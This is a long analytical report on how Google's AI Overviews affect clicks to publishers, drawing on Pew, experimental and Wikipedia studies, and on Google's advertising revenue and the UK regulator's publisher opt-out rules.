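Some widely quoted figures start well before AI Overviews existed. Business Insider's organic search traffic fell 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to the UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but AI Overviews launched two years into that period. Other figures measure only search's share of traffic. Search engines supplied just 12 percent of page views for North American publishers in Chartbeat's autumn data, but Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, cautions that a lower share does not prove that search sent fewer readers. The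 share also falls when more people arrive by other routes.

Averages also hide large differences between publishers. Over two years, search referrals fell by 60 percent for small publishers (those with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day), 47 percent for medium-sized ones and 22 percent for large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

### What 900 Americans clicked on

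Chapekis and colleagues at Pew looked at individual searches instead of a site's total traffic. Their March 2025 sample covered 900 adults who made 68,879 distinct Google queries, and they noted what each person did after every visit to a results page.

| What the person did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
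| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People clicked a search result about half as often when the page had a summary, and they clicked the summary's sources only 1 percent of the time. That figure may be slightly low because the researchers could match clicks only to the first three cited links.

Comparing searches with and without summaries doesn't isolate the effect of the summaries, because Google shows them for particular kinds of search. Someone who types an airline's name wants the airline's website and will click through to it regardless of what else is on the page. Someone who asks how long a cat can go without water wants one fact, and might have found it in a featured snippet before AI Overviews existed. The second search is much more likely to produce a summary and much less likely to end in a click, so the two groups would differ even if the summaries had no effect.

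Chapekis and colleagues reduced this problem with a regression that controlled for the length of each search, whether it was a question, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each panel member tended to click. The association remained. For a basic query that was not a question, the odds of a click were roughly half as high when a summary appeared. But the regression doesn't measure what the person wanted. A search for an airline's name and a search for a cat's weight can both be two words long, but only the airline search requires a visit to a website. The researchers therefore don't claim that summaries cause people to click less.

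Google rejected the study when Pew first published it in July 2025, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The claim of a skewed queryset is hard to accept without more detail, because the panel was recruited to represent American adults. The criticism of the methodology has some merit. The researchers retrieved the results pages weeks after the searches, so some pages they recorded as having a summary may not have had one when the person saw them. Such errors would usually make searches with and without summaries look more alike, so they are unlikely to have produced the gap between them.

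### An experiment that hid the summaries

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided the problem of intent by randomly choosing who would see the summaries. They recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and asked them to install a Chrome extension. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 qualified and took part.

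The extension assigned each person to one of three groups. It changed nothing for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. The researchers observed each person for up to two weeks in January and February 2026.

The extension also recorded when Google would have shown a summary to someone in the second group, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without the summary. Chance alone determined who saw the summary, so differences in what people wanted should have balanced out between the groups.

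The figures below come from PPC Land's report on the June 2026 revision of the paper. They cover only searches that triggered an AI Overview, about 41 percent of the total.

| | Summary visible | Summary hidden | Effect of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 | 39.8% fewer |
| Share of searches that were zero-click | 73% | 54% | 34.5% more |

Showing the summary reduces clicks from 0.62 to 0.37, a fall of about 40 percent. Hiding it raises clicks by about 68 percent, not 40, because the increase is measured from the lower figure.

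The April draft reported slightly smaller effects, 38 percent fewer clicks and 33 percent more zero-click searches. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion. The revised figures also appear in the abstract of a July seminar, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026).

Organic clicks here include clicks on the links inside a summary, so the 40 percent loss already accounts for the visits those links bring. In an article about their results, Agarwal and Sen wrote that these links contributed only about 8 percent of all clicks.

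Several checks support the result. On searches that did not trigger a summary, the extension had nothing to remove, and the two groups clicked about equally often. More than 95 percent of people in both groups said afterwards that they noticed no change or were unsure, so they are unlikely to have altered their behaviour to suit the researchers. The experiment had fewer participants than its registered target of about 1,500 (Agarwal and Sen, 2026, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*). But Agarwal and Sen had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points, and the change in zero-click searches was 19 points.

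### Which clicks disappear?

Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 percent of them. In the April draft, people made 0.32 clicks per search with a summary there and 0.60 with it hidden. When the summary was further down, hiding it made no difference. Google chooses the position, though, and may put summaries lower for searches in which people were going to click anyway, so moving every summary down the page would not necessarily restore the lost visits.

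The first organic result lost the most clicks. It received 0.12 clicks per search with a summary above it, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the summary. A publisher in first place therefore has more to lose than one in sixth, which received few clicks even without a summary.

The loss was large for informational searches, which made up 71 percent of the sample. The researchers found no clear effect for searches aimed at a particular website or at buying something, but these groups were small and the estimates imprecise. Clicks on advertisements did not change measurably either.

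Clicking fell more among people over 37 than among younger people, and more among those comfortable with AI tools than among those less comfortable with them. The decline was similar for men and women.

### Did users gain anything?

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated Google Search on a five-point scale. The average score for overall satisfaction was 4.0 both with and without summaries. Scores for the quality of information and the ease of finding it were also practically identical.

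This weakens the argument that a better service for users justifies publishers' losses. The summaries may still have been useful. The survey asked for general impressions, so it could have missed a few seconds saved on each search, and nobody tested whether participants found correct answers.

The experiment covered only Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer. On a phone, a summary takes up much more of the screen, so the loss of visits might be larger. Two weeks is also too short to show how people's habits change over time.

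The results for AI Mode are less reliable because many people in that group removed the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people using ordinary Google Search with AI Overviews, and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. Agarwal and Sen treat this part of the study as exploratory. People who had chosen AI Mode for themselves might well have rated it higher.

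### What happened to Wikipedia?

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how much traffic was lost by Wikipedia, which publishes its traffic figures and has versions of the same article in many languages. An experiment on users can't show the loss for a particular site.

The latest version of the paper, from October 2026, compares English articles with their German and French versions. AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024, but did not reach Germany until March 2025 or France until July 2026. The German and French articles therefore indicate what might have happened to the English ones without the feature.

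Suppose, with invented numbers, that the English article on cat vaccination received 1,000 visits a month from search engines before May 2024 and 900 afterwards, while the German one went from 100 to 95. The English article kept 90 percent of its visits and the German one 95 percent. Dividing 90 by 95 gives 0.947, so the English article lost about 5.3 percent relative to the German one. In this method, known as difference-in-differences, that gap is the estimated effect of AI Overviews. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influences both versions equally, such as a disease outbreak that makes cat owners everywhere look up vaccines.

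Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared monthly search traffic to English articles with traffic to their German and French versions from December 2023 to December 2024. The comparison covered about 500,000 articles with a German version and 531,000 with a French one. English articles lost 5.45 percent of their search visits relative to the German versions and 4.82 percent relative to the French ones. The researchers estimated the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

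The estimate assumes that English traffic would otherwise have followed German and French traffic. The evidence for this is decent. The languages showed no significant difference in trend over the five months before the launch, and when the researchers pretended the launch had happened two months earlier, they found no significant fall.

They also calculated how far the assumption could fail before the result disappeared. The traffic gap between the languages had moved up and down a little before the launch. The estimated fall remains distinguishable from zero if later monthly drift was no more than about 35 to 40 percent of the largest earlier movement. If the drift was larger, the data can't rule out that AI Overviews had no effect.

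### Where did the 15 percent figure come from?

Earlier versions of the Wikipedia paper put the loss at about 15 percent, and other researchers still cite that number. The April 2026 version compared 52,262 English articles with their Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions, and counted all page views instead of only visits from search. It covered the period up to the day before AI Overviews launched in India, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil in mid-August 2024.

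The most important difference was probably that the April version subtracted numbers of views, while the October version compares percentages. The averages in the April paper show how much this matters. The figures for the four comparison languages are combined here, weighted by each language's number of articles.

| | English | Four comparison languages |
|---|---|---|
| Daily views per article, before | 1,458 | 153 |
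| Daily views per article, after | 1,216 | 133 |
| Change in views | −242 | −21 |
| Change in percent | −16.6% | −13.5% |

English articles lost 242 views a day, while the comparison articles lost 21. The difference of 221 views is 15 percent of the original English audience. But the comparison articles had only 153 views a day to begin with, so they could not have lost 242. In percentage terms, they fell almost as much as the English articles, and the remaining gap is only about 3.5 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan reported this smaller estimate in April as one of their checks, but presented 15 percent as their main result.

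The estimate also depends on which language English is compared with. In the October version, a comparison with Japanese articles up to July 2024 gives a fall of 16.53 percent, even when calculated in percentages. Japanese search traffic rose slightly after April while English traffic fell. One possible reason is that American students start their summer break weeks before Japanese students, and German and French school calendars are closer to the American one. The German and French comparisons also cover eight months after the launch instead of three. They are better evidence, but the Japanese result is a reason not to treat 5 percent as exact.

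### From one search to a whole website

A 40 percent loss on searches with a summary is compatible with a 5 percent loss for Wikipedia, because most visits to a site do not come from such searches. The percentage fall in a site's search visits is roughly the share of those visits that come from searches with a summary, multiplied by the percentage lost on those searches.

| Share of a site's search visits exposed to summaries | Fall in search visits, at 39.8% each |
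|---|---|
| 13.7% | 5.5% |
| 18% | 7.2% |
| 41% | 16.3% |
| 84% | 33.4% |

The shares in the table are appearance rates from the studies of Google searches. The lowest share gives almost exactly the fall that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found in their German comparison. The match is partly a coincidence, since their study covers 2024 and the search studies cover 2026. But a low share is plausible for English Wikipedia in 2024, because many of its readers lived in countries where AI Overviews were unavailable for most of that year.

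Industry estimates cited in the Wikipedia paper attribute 70 to 80 percent of Wikipedia's incoming traffic to search, so a 5 percent fall in search visits would reduce total visits by about 4 percent.

Agarwal and Sen's data show the same dilution among their participants. Over two weeks, people who could see summaries made about 51 organic clicks each across all their searches, compared with 60 for those who could not. The drop was roughly 15 percent, far less than 40 percent, because most of their searches did not trigger a summary.

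By this rule, a website that answers parents' questions about babies could lose a third of its search visits, because summaries appear for most such questions. AI Overviews could explain all of the 33 percent fall in Chartbeat's data only if about 83 percent of the news sites' search visits were exposed to them, and the later 40 percent fall only if practically all were. Google shows summaries for far fewer searches than that, particularly on news subjects. AI Overviews probably account for some of the decline in news traffic, but they do not account for most of it unless they are much more damaging to news sites than to others.

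### Do more searches make up for the lost clicks?

Google's strongest counterargument is that total clicks may not fall even if each search leads to fewer, because people search more when they get AI Overviews. Google says the feature has increased queries by over 10 percent for the types of searches that show it.

Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in how much people searched, but their experiment was too small to test this claim. People with summaries made about 98 searches in two weeks and people without them made about 93, with a margin of error of around 17 searches on the difference. Google's figure applies only to queries that show summaries, so it would mean roughly four extra searches per person, too few for the experiment to detect.

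Even if Google is right, the increase in searches is much too small to make up for the clicks publishers lose. With 10 percent more searches and 39.8 percent fewer clicks on each, total clicks from these searches would still fall by about 34 percent. Searches would have to increase by 66 percent to keep total clicks the same.

Reid's claim of stable clicks has a similar problem. She also wrote that people were searching more than ever. If searches grew while clicks stayed about the same, the average search led to fewer clicks. The total could also be stable only because clicks from other parts of Search grew, in which case some sites could still have lost visitors.

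### Are the remaining clicks better?

Reid defined "quality clicks" as those where the user does not quickly return to Google, and said Google was sending slightly more of them than a year before. According to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she argued in an April 2026 interview that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, takes one fact and leaves. Taylor argued along the same lines at the March briefing, saying that people who click through from an AI Overview spend longer on the website.

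If Reid is right, hiding the summaries should bring back many short, uninterested visits. Agarwal and Sen looked for such visits by measuring how often people returned to the results with the back button, how many visits ended within ten seconds without further activity, and how long people stayed on the page. None of these measures differed meaningfully between the groups.

That is good evidence against Reid's explanation, because hiding the summaries added so many clicks that a large number of poor ones would have changed the averages. Measurements of time spent on a page are often unreliable, but the other two results point the same way. Google has data on far more visits and could publish its own comparison. Its August 2025 post gives no figures for quality clicks and does not define a quick return. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* notes that the post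 also does not identify which sites are gaining visits and which are losing them.

### What do "billions of clicks" show?

Reid wrote in August 2025 that Google sends "billions of clicks to the web every day". Pichai (2025) repeated the claim to investors that October, attributing the clicks to "Search and its AI experiences". The figure therefore covers all of Google Search, including the many results pages without an AI Overview.

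A claim of "billions" of clicks a day would be true whether or not AI Overviews reduce visits. Google handles about 13.7 billion searches a day. Across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's April draft, people made 0.52 clicks per search with summaries and 0.64 without. At those rates, Google's searches would produce about seven billion clicks a day with summaries and nearly nine billion without. Publishers want to know the difference between those totals, but both are in the billions.

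In July 2026 Pichai said that Google was "now sending billions of clicks to websites every week through AI features in Search". Comparing this figure with the earlier claim cannot show a trend, because the two cover different groups of clicks over different periods. The statement also leaves out how many people would have clicked anyway, and whether a click "through" an AI feature has to be on a link inside the AI answer.

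Pew's data suggest that cited links in AI Overviews could not have supplied billions of clicks a week on their own, at least in 2025. By the earlier estimate, Google shows 57 to 75 billion AI Overviews a month, or about 13 to 17 billion a week. If 1 percent of them led to a click on a source, that would be 130 to 170 million clicks a week. Pichai's figure may include many clicks from AI Mode, or clicks on ordinary results below a summary. People may also click cited links more often than they did in March 2025, because Google has added more of them. Pichai gave no breakdown that would help show which explanation is right.

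### Did Reddit gain from AI Overviews?

Some sites may benefit from AI Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) examines Reddit, a discussion site made up of communities on separate subjects. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but does not allow AI Overviews to cite them. The study used 34,329 of these as a comparison group for 70,683 general communities that AI Overviews can cite.

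After AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0 percent relative to the adult ones. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent. The effect was more than twice as large in communities based on experience, such as those for personal advice, as in communities that mostly exchange facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a summary can replace factual posts but makes people curious to read discussions. A traveller who learns from an AI Overview that cats need a carrier doesn't need Reddit for that, but might still want to read how other owners got through a three-hour flight.

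But the study measures comments, not visits. Most people who arrive from a search probably read without commenting, so a community could gain comments while losing readers.

The comparison may also reflect changes unrelated to Google's summaries. Comments in general communities rose from 105.4 to 114.5 a day, while those in adult communities fell from 32.3 to 28.8. More than a quarter of the estimated gain comes from that fall, which may have had other causes. Google's change to its ranking algorithm in the same month could also have helped the general communities.

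Still, the result fits Reid's statement that people increasingly want forums and first-hand perspectives, and it is a reason not to apply the Wikipedia figure to every site. The advantage may not have lasted. When Zhang and colleagues extended their data to December 2025, after AI Mode had launched worldwide, experience-based communities' extra gain in comments had disappeared, and their extra gain in the number of people commenting had shrunk by 59 percent. They attribute this to users being able to ask the AI a follow-up question instead of going to Reddit for the details.

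## How does Google earn money from AI Overviews?

Google earns money from AI Overviews by selling advertisements on the results pages where they appear, largely as it does on any other results page. In 2025 it told investors that AI Overviews earned about as much as ordinary results. Outsiders can't check this, because Alphabet reports its search advertising revenue as a single sum and advertisers get no separate figures for AI Overviews. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced visits to websites but made no measurable difference to clicks on advertisements.

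### The auction

Google runs an automatic auction for ad positions each time someone makes a search that advertisers want to reach. Advertisers choose keywords and set the most they will pay for a click. Google then ranks them by their bids and by its estimate of quality, which includes how useful the advertiser's page is likely to be. In a simplified example with invented numbers, one shop selling pet carriers bids $2 and has a quality score of 5, while another bids $3 and has a score of 3. Multiplying bid by quality gives 10 for the first shop and 9 for the second, so the first wins with the lower bid. It pays Google about $1.80 per click, just enough to match its rival, and nothing if nobody clicks.

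Google sells advertisements in AI Overviews through its existing auction. *Google Ads + AI Overviews*, a guide on the marketing site SEO.com, lists the same factors as before: the bid, the Quality Score and the visitor's experience of the advertiser's page. AI Overviews changes where an advertisement can appear and which searches it can match.

### Around the summary or inside it

Google limits ads inside a summary much more tightly than ads around it, according to the July 2026 version of its help page for advertisers.

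| | Above or below the summary | Inside the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | All 200 or more with AI Overviews | 12, in English only |
| Formats | Text, shopping, local and app | Text and shopping |
| Must be relevant to | The search | The search and the summary |
| Extra excluded subjects | None listed | Adult content, alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare, politics and others |

The 12 countries with advertisements in AI Overviews are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, two countries in Africa (Nigeria and Kenya) and six in Asia (India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines). American phone users got them first, on 3 October 2024, according to *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026). The other 11 countries followed on 19 December 2025. Google did not announce the expansion, and advertisers found out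 from an edit to the help page, according to PPC Land's *Google quietly expands AI Overview ads to 11 countries without fanfare*.

That was less than three months before Taylor's briefing. The new countries included the Philippines and Nigeria, where the press covered his remarks, and India, where he held a roundtable at about the same time. This may be a coincidence, but it would explain why a Google advertising executive was telling journalists there how many people see AI Overviews.

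Google announced the requirement that an advertisement suit both the search and the summary in its launch post for the format, *New ways for marketers to reach customers with AI Overviews and Lens*. Its help page gives the example of someone who asks why their pool is green and how to clean it. The question isn't obviously commercial, but the AI Overview may suggest removing debris or vacuuming the pool, and Google's systems can infer from that text that the person might buy something. A shop's advertisement for pool vacuum cleaners then becomes eligible to appear.

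In this example, the model's text helps create the place for an advertisement. Google therefore has a financial reason to prefer summaries that mention things people can buy. This isn't evidence that Google does prefer them, but it is a good reason for outsiders to test whether it does.

### What advertisers can control

Advertisers cannot choose to appear only inside AI Overviews or opt out of appearing there. If a campaign is eligible and wins the auction, Google decides where its ad appears. The same ad could appear above or below the summary or inside it, but not both at once, according to a May 2025 Google statement in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Ads Can Show Above/Below or Within AI Overviews* (2025).

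Google also does not report results separately for ads in AI Overviews. It counts them as "Top Ads", together with other ads near the top of the page. The owner of the pet-carrier shop can see how many clicks the campaign received, but not how many came from an AI Overview or whether those visitors bought anything. Advertisers are the outsiders best placed to test Google's claims about the format, but Google does not give them the data they need.

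Advertisers have more control over keyword matching than they had in the summer. Exact match covers only searches that mean the same as the chosen keyword, phrase match also covers searches that include that meaning, and broad match covers related searches. In July, Google required broad match or one of its more automated campaign types for ads inside summaries, arguing that advertisers were unlikely to have chosen keywords for the complex questions that summaries answer.

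On 28 October 2026, Google made exact and phrase keywords eligible for AI Overviews when the search itself shows direct commercial intent (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews*). A shop that has chosen "pool vacuum cleaners" as an exact keyword can now appear when someone searches for that product, but it still needs broad match or one of the more automated campaign types to appear for the question about the green pool.

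In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Philipp Schindler said that more than 30 percent of customers' search spending went through two of Google's automated campaigns, AI Max and Performance Max. He added that advertisers using them were getting more sales or other results for the same money, though this is Google's own assessment of products it sells.

### How often do the advertisements appear?

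In the Washington University study, 2.16 percent of the 7,583 results pages with an AI Overview (about 164) had a sponsored result anywhere on the page, and none had one inside the summary. For similar searches, the true share of summaries containing a sponsored result was therefore probably below one in 2,500.

But the sample consisted of trending searches, and few of them came from people who wanted to buy something. More than a third of the summaries were about sport, and only five were about beauty and fashion, one of the topics closest to shopping. Another 1,116 were about health, politics, or business and finance, where Google's exclusions would have kept out many advertisements. The result is good evidence that people reading about the news rarely saw an advertisement inside an AI Overview in spring 2026, but it hardly applies to people comparing products to buy.

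The study also ended six months before Google opened the placement to exact and phrase keywords. Schwartz quotes a 3 December post in which an advertiser reported seeing his own search campaigns inside AI Overviews that morning. This confirms that the placement is in use, but one sighting isn't enough to estimate how often ads appear there. Researchers could estimate this by repeating the Washington University method with product searches in the 12 eligible countries.

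### What does a search with a summary earn?

Google told investors in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as ordinary results. Google may have compared the same kinds of search with and without a summary, in which case adding one costs it no advertising income. Or it may have compared the average page with a summary to the average page without one, which would be weaker evidence because the two groups contain different searches. The first comparison is more likely, since Google can withhold summaries from some users and compare the income. It also fits Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which advertising clicks stayed flat, though their estimate was imprecise.

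Alphabet's search revenue was $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At five trillion searches a year, Google handles 1.25 trillion a quarter, so each search brought in about 4.8 cents on average. The real average is probably lower, because the number of searches had grown since Google published that total, and because Alphabet's revenue line, "Search & other", also includes advertising in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play. Revenue also varies widely between searches. Most show no advertisement and earn nothing, while a click from someone choosing a mortgage can cost an advertiser many dollars.

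If AI Overviews appeared on 13.7 to 18 percent of searches and those searches earned as much as the average search, they would bring in about $8 billion to $11 billion a quarter. This estimate is probably too high, because the summaries appear mainly for questions and advertisers pay most to reach people who are ready to buy. Google would also have earned most of this money from the same searches without AI Overviews.

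An AI answer also costs more to produce than a list of links, so the same revenue could mean lower profit. But in April 2026 Pichai said the cost of core AI responses had fallen by more than 30 percent since AI Overviews and AI Mode moved to Gemini 3. The operating margin of Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, was 45.3 percent that quarter, and its operating income rose 24 percent. The summaries evidently haven't made the division unprofitable, but its results don't list them separately.

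### Why AI Mode earns less

Alphabet told investors on 28 October 2026 that strong growth in AI Mode queries had held back search revenue because of "the lower monetization we were seeing" there, according to the passage quoted in Rijo (2026), *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 ordinary searches earn 5 cents each, or $50 in total. If 100 of them move to AI Mode and earn 2 cents each, the total drops to $47, a loss of 6 percent. Google could make up the difference if people asked 150 more questions in AI Mode, or if it showed enough ads there to earn 5 cents per question.

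This affects AI Overviews too, because a person who expands a summary or asks a follow-up question can end up in AI Mode, a part of Search that earns less. Google's average income per search could therefore fall even if summaries still earned the ordinary rate and the 2025 statement about AI Overviews remained true.

Google is putting more advertisements in AI Mode. On the day of the October results, it announced that it was extending them from the United States to ten more countries, all those in the December 2025 expansion except Indonesia. It also planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom by the end of the year, and was launching advertisements on follow-up questions in the United States.

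Two weeks later, the search consultant Glenn Gabe posted screenshots of an AI Mode conversation about golf shoes. Four sponsored products appeared below the answer, and clicking one of the answer's sources opened a panel with more sponsored shops. Rijo notes that at least one of these formats first appeared in March, so it was not a response to the October results.

### Search revenue in 2026

Search revenue grew more slowly in each quarter of 2026. Alphabet reported year-over-year growth of 19 percent in the first quarter, and Pichai reported 17 percent in the second. In the third, revenue rose 12 percent to $63.35 billion, according to Alphabet figures reported by Rijo. *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) links the slowdown to an 8 percent fall in Alphabet's share price.

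According to the company's quarterly filing, as reported in Rijo (2026), *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, people clicked on 8 percent more advertisements in the third quarter than a year before, and the average price per click rose 4 percent. Together, these increases amount to growth of about 12 percent, which matches the revenue figure. Over the first nine months, clicks rose 11 percent and prices again rose 4 percent, so clicks must have grown about 12 or 13 percent in the first half of the year. Nearly all of the slowdown therefore came from slower growth in clicks, not from prices.

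That pattern fits Alphabet's explanation, since people who move to a product with fewer ads have fewer chances to click on one. But the click count also includes Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, and does not separate AI Mode from ordinary results.

AI Overviews cannot account for all of the growth either. Alphabet attributed the first quarter's increase mainly to advertisers in retail and finance. Google does not place finance ads inside AI Overviews, so the finance part of the growth must have come from ads elsewhere. Exchange rates also contributed. Alphabet's total revenue grew 22 percent that quarter but 19 percent without currency effects, which the company said had strongly benefited Google Services. Google was also using Gemini to match ads to searches and set bids across its advertising business, on pages with and without summaries.

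The timing also makes it harder to credit the summaries with raising revenue, because revenue growth fell from 19 to 12 percent while the audience for AI Overviews was growing. If 19 percent growth were proof that the summaries help Google's business, the drop to 12 percent would have to count against them. Outsiders could isolate the summaries' effect only if Google published what the same searches earn with and without one.

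### Did Gemini cut irrelevant advertisements by 40 percent?

Taylor's claim that Gemini had reduced irrelevant advertisements by about 40 percent is about Google's advertising systems in general, not AI Overviews. Akintaro reports the figure but does not say how Google defined "irrelevant", what period the figure covers or how Google measured it. Google might have asked human reviewers to judge advertisements, counted how often users dismissed them, or relied on a model's predictions, and these methods could give very different results.

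The size of the improvement also depends on how many advertisements were irrelevant before. If 20 in every 100 were irrelevant, a 40 percent cut leaves 12, and the number of relevant ones rises from 80 to 88, an increase of 10 percent. If only 5 in 100 were irrelevant, the same cut leaves 3, and the number of relevant ones rises by about 2 percent. Google could also achieve part of the 40 percent cut by showing fewer advertisements for searches where it had nothing suitable.

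Six weeks after the briefing, Schindler gave investors a smaller number, saying that Gemini and other AI work was making ads nearly 10 percent more relevant. He had just described changes in Discover and Google Maps, so this was probably a different measurement. But as the first invented example shows, the two figures could describe improvements of the same size.

Google usually earns nothing from an advertisement that people ignore, so it has a clear reason to want better matching. An improvement is plausible, but without a definition and a starting rate, readers can infer little from the 40 percent figure about how much users or advertisers gained.

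### Advertising on the pages that Google cites

Many of the websites that AI Overviews draws on also depend on advertising. Xu and colleagues found ads on at least 50.6 percent of the cited pages in their sample. The figure does not measure how much those pages earn, and a page without ads may still make money from subscriptions or sales.

The owner of a page with advertisements can earn money from a visit even if the reader stays only long enough to find one fact. If a traveller reads pet vaccination rules in the summary and leaves, a vet's website cannot show its advertisements, but Google has already shown any that appeared around the summary.

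Google loses some income in this case too, because its Google Network business sells advertising on other companies' websites and apps. But that business brought in only $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, down 4 percent from a year earlier, compared with $60.4 billion from Search & other. In the third quarter, the number of advertisements shown across the network fell 14 percent while the average price rose 14 percent, which implies that revenue fell about 2 percent.

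Rijo reports that within Google's network, AdSense, which serves websites, shrank while AdMob, which serves apps, grew. Fewer visits to websites would produce this pattern, but so would websites switching to another advertising company. Even if AI Overviews caused some of the decline, Google has less to lose from it than publishers do, because it has to share the income from ads on their pages with them, but not the income from ads on its own results page.

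## Can websites keep their pages out of AI Overviews?

Since 31 August 2026, website owners anywhere have been able to keep their pages out of AI Overviews while staying in Google's ordinary results. At the time of Taylor's briefing in March, opting out also damaged their ordinary results. The change followed pressure from the UK's competition regulator. Publishers have been slow to use the new option, partly because Google can usually summarise somebody else's page instead.

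### The settings available in March 2026

Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for its ordinary results and for AI Overviews, so blocking Googlebot keeps a site out of both. Owners could also add instructions to a page's code or to robots.txt, a file that holds a site's rules for crawlers.

| Setting | What it does | Effect on AI Overviews | Effect on ordinary results |
|---|---|---|---|
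| noindex | Removes a page from Google Search | Keeps the page out | The page disappears |
| nosnippet | Removes the text preview under a link | Keeps the page out | The link appears without a preview |
| max-snippet | Limits the length of the preview | Limits how much text Google can use | The preview may be shorter |
| data-nosnippet | Excludes a marked passage from the preview | Keeps that passage out | The preview cannot use the passage |
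| Google-Extended | Limits the use of pages for Gemini | None | None |

The preview settings affect AI Overviews because Google cites only pages that can appear with a snippet. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirmed that the company's older settings for featured snippets and image previews also apply to AI Overviews. But if a vet had put nosnippet on an article about calming cats, its search result would have had no description, and fewer people would probably have clicked on it than on competitors' links with a few lines of text.

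The Google-Extended setting did not keep pages out of AI Overviews, though site owners could easily have thought it did. According to PPC Land, it controls whether Google can train future Gemini models on a site's pages, and whether the Gemini app and Vertex AI, a service for software developers, can ground their answers in them. Gemini models also write AI Overviews, but the setting did not apply to these summaries because Google treats them as part of Search. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that testimony in the US antitrust hearings confirmed Google could use a publisher's pages in AI Overviews even if the publisher had opted out of AI training.

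The Next Web's *UK forces Google to let publishers opt out of AI search results* describes the publishers' position as a choice between accepting the summaries and disappearing from Search. Publishers also had a third choice, nosnippet, but it was unattractive for sites that depend on search visits.

### The UK conduct requirement

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025, which lets the regulator set rules for how Google runs its search service. On 28 January 2026, the CMA proposed that publishers be able to withhold their pages from Google's generative AI.

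Google replied that it was exploring an opt-out but wanted to avoid "a fragmented or confusing experience". In February a senior Google executive told a London publishing conference that building an opt-out would be a huge engineering challenge, PPC Land reports. On 18 March, about a week after promoting the reach of AI Overviews at Taylor's briefing, Google said in its formal response to the regulator that it was developing the controls.

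The CMA imposed its rules on 3 June. Google began testing a switch with some UK sites the same day, less than four months after the executive's warning.

Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their pages from its generative AI, give them figures on how users engage with the pages it uses, and take reasonable steps to credit those pages clearly and accurately. Google must not demote a site in ordinary results for opting out. Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026.

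The British rules protect publishers from any country, but only in answers that Google shows to users in the UK. Google went further than it had to by offering the switch worldwide. An American publisher that wants to stay out of summaries shown to Americans is therefore relying on Google's policy.

### What did publishers ask for?

Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for Search and for AI. A site could then block one without blocking the other, and see how often Google collected its pages for each purpose. Google called this an extreme remedy that would disrupt Search. The CMA decided that separate crawlers and better settings would work about equally well, since a regulator would still have to check what Google did with the pages after collecting them. It chose settings because they would cost less.

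Publishers also asked for separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode. A vet might want AI Overviews to cite the clinic's website in a short summary, but not want AI Mode to use it to answer every follow-up question. Google argued that the two products increasingly work as one. The CMA accepted a single switch because it thought too many options could make it harder for publishers to choose well. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association still objects that publishers must opt out of all the features or none, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*.

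Publishers had more success with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular job. They feared that Google could fine-tune its models on pages it was no longer allowed to use for grounding. Google said that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost visits and that restricting it could make its ranking less accurate. The CMA sided with the publishers, but Google does not have to remove material a model has already learned.

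The rules also don't cover open-source datasets. Google cannot pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it can use the same text if it appears in a dataset that anyone can download. Publishers objected that some of these datasets may be illegal. The CMA replied that its rules concern pages Google collects from the open web.

The CMA dropped a proposal to require Google to publish measures of how factual its AI answers are. It accepted that the requirement could put Google at a disadvantage, because competitors would not have to publish comparable figures. Google must still explain how it checks its answers, and it probably wrote its November document on attribution and factuality for this purpose.

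### How does the switch work?

Site owners can opt out through a setting in Search Console that covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the generative AI features in Discover. Sites are included by default. If an owner opts out, Google stops linking to the site in these features and stops using its pages to ground their answers. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, this usually takes one or two days, though some pages take longer because Google's systems keep stored copies.

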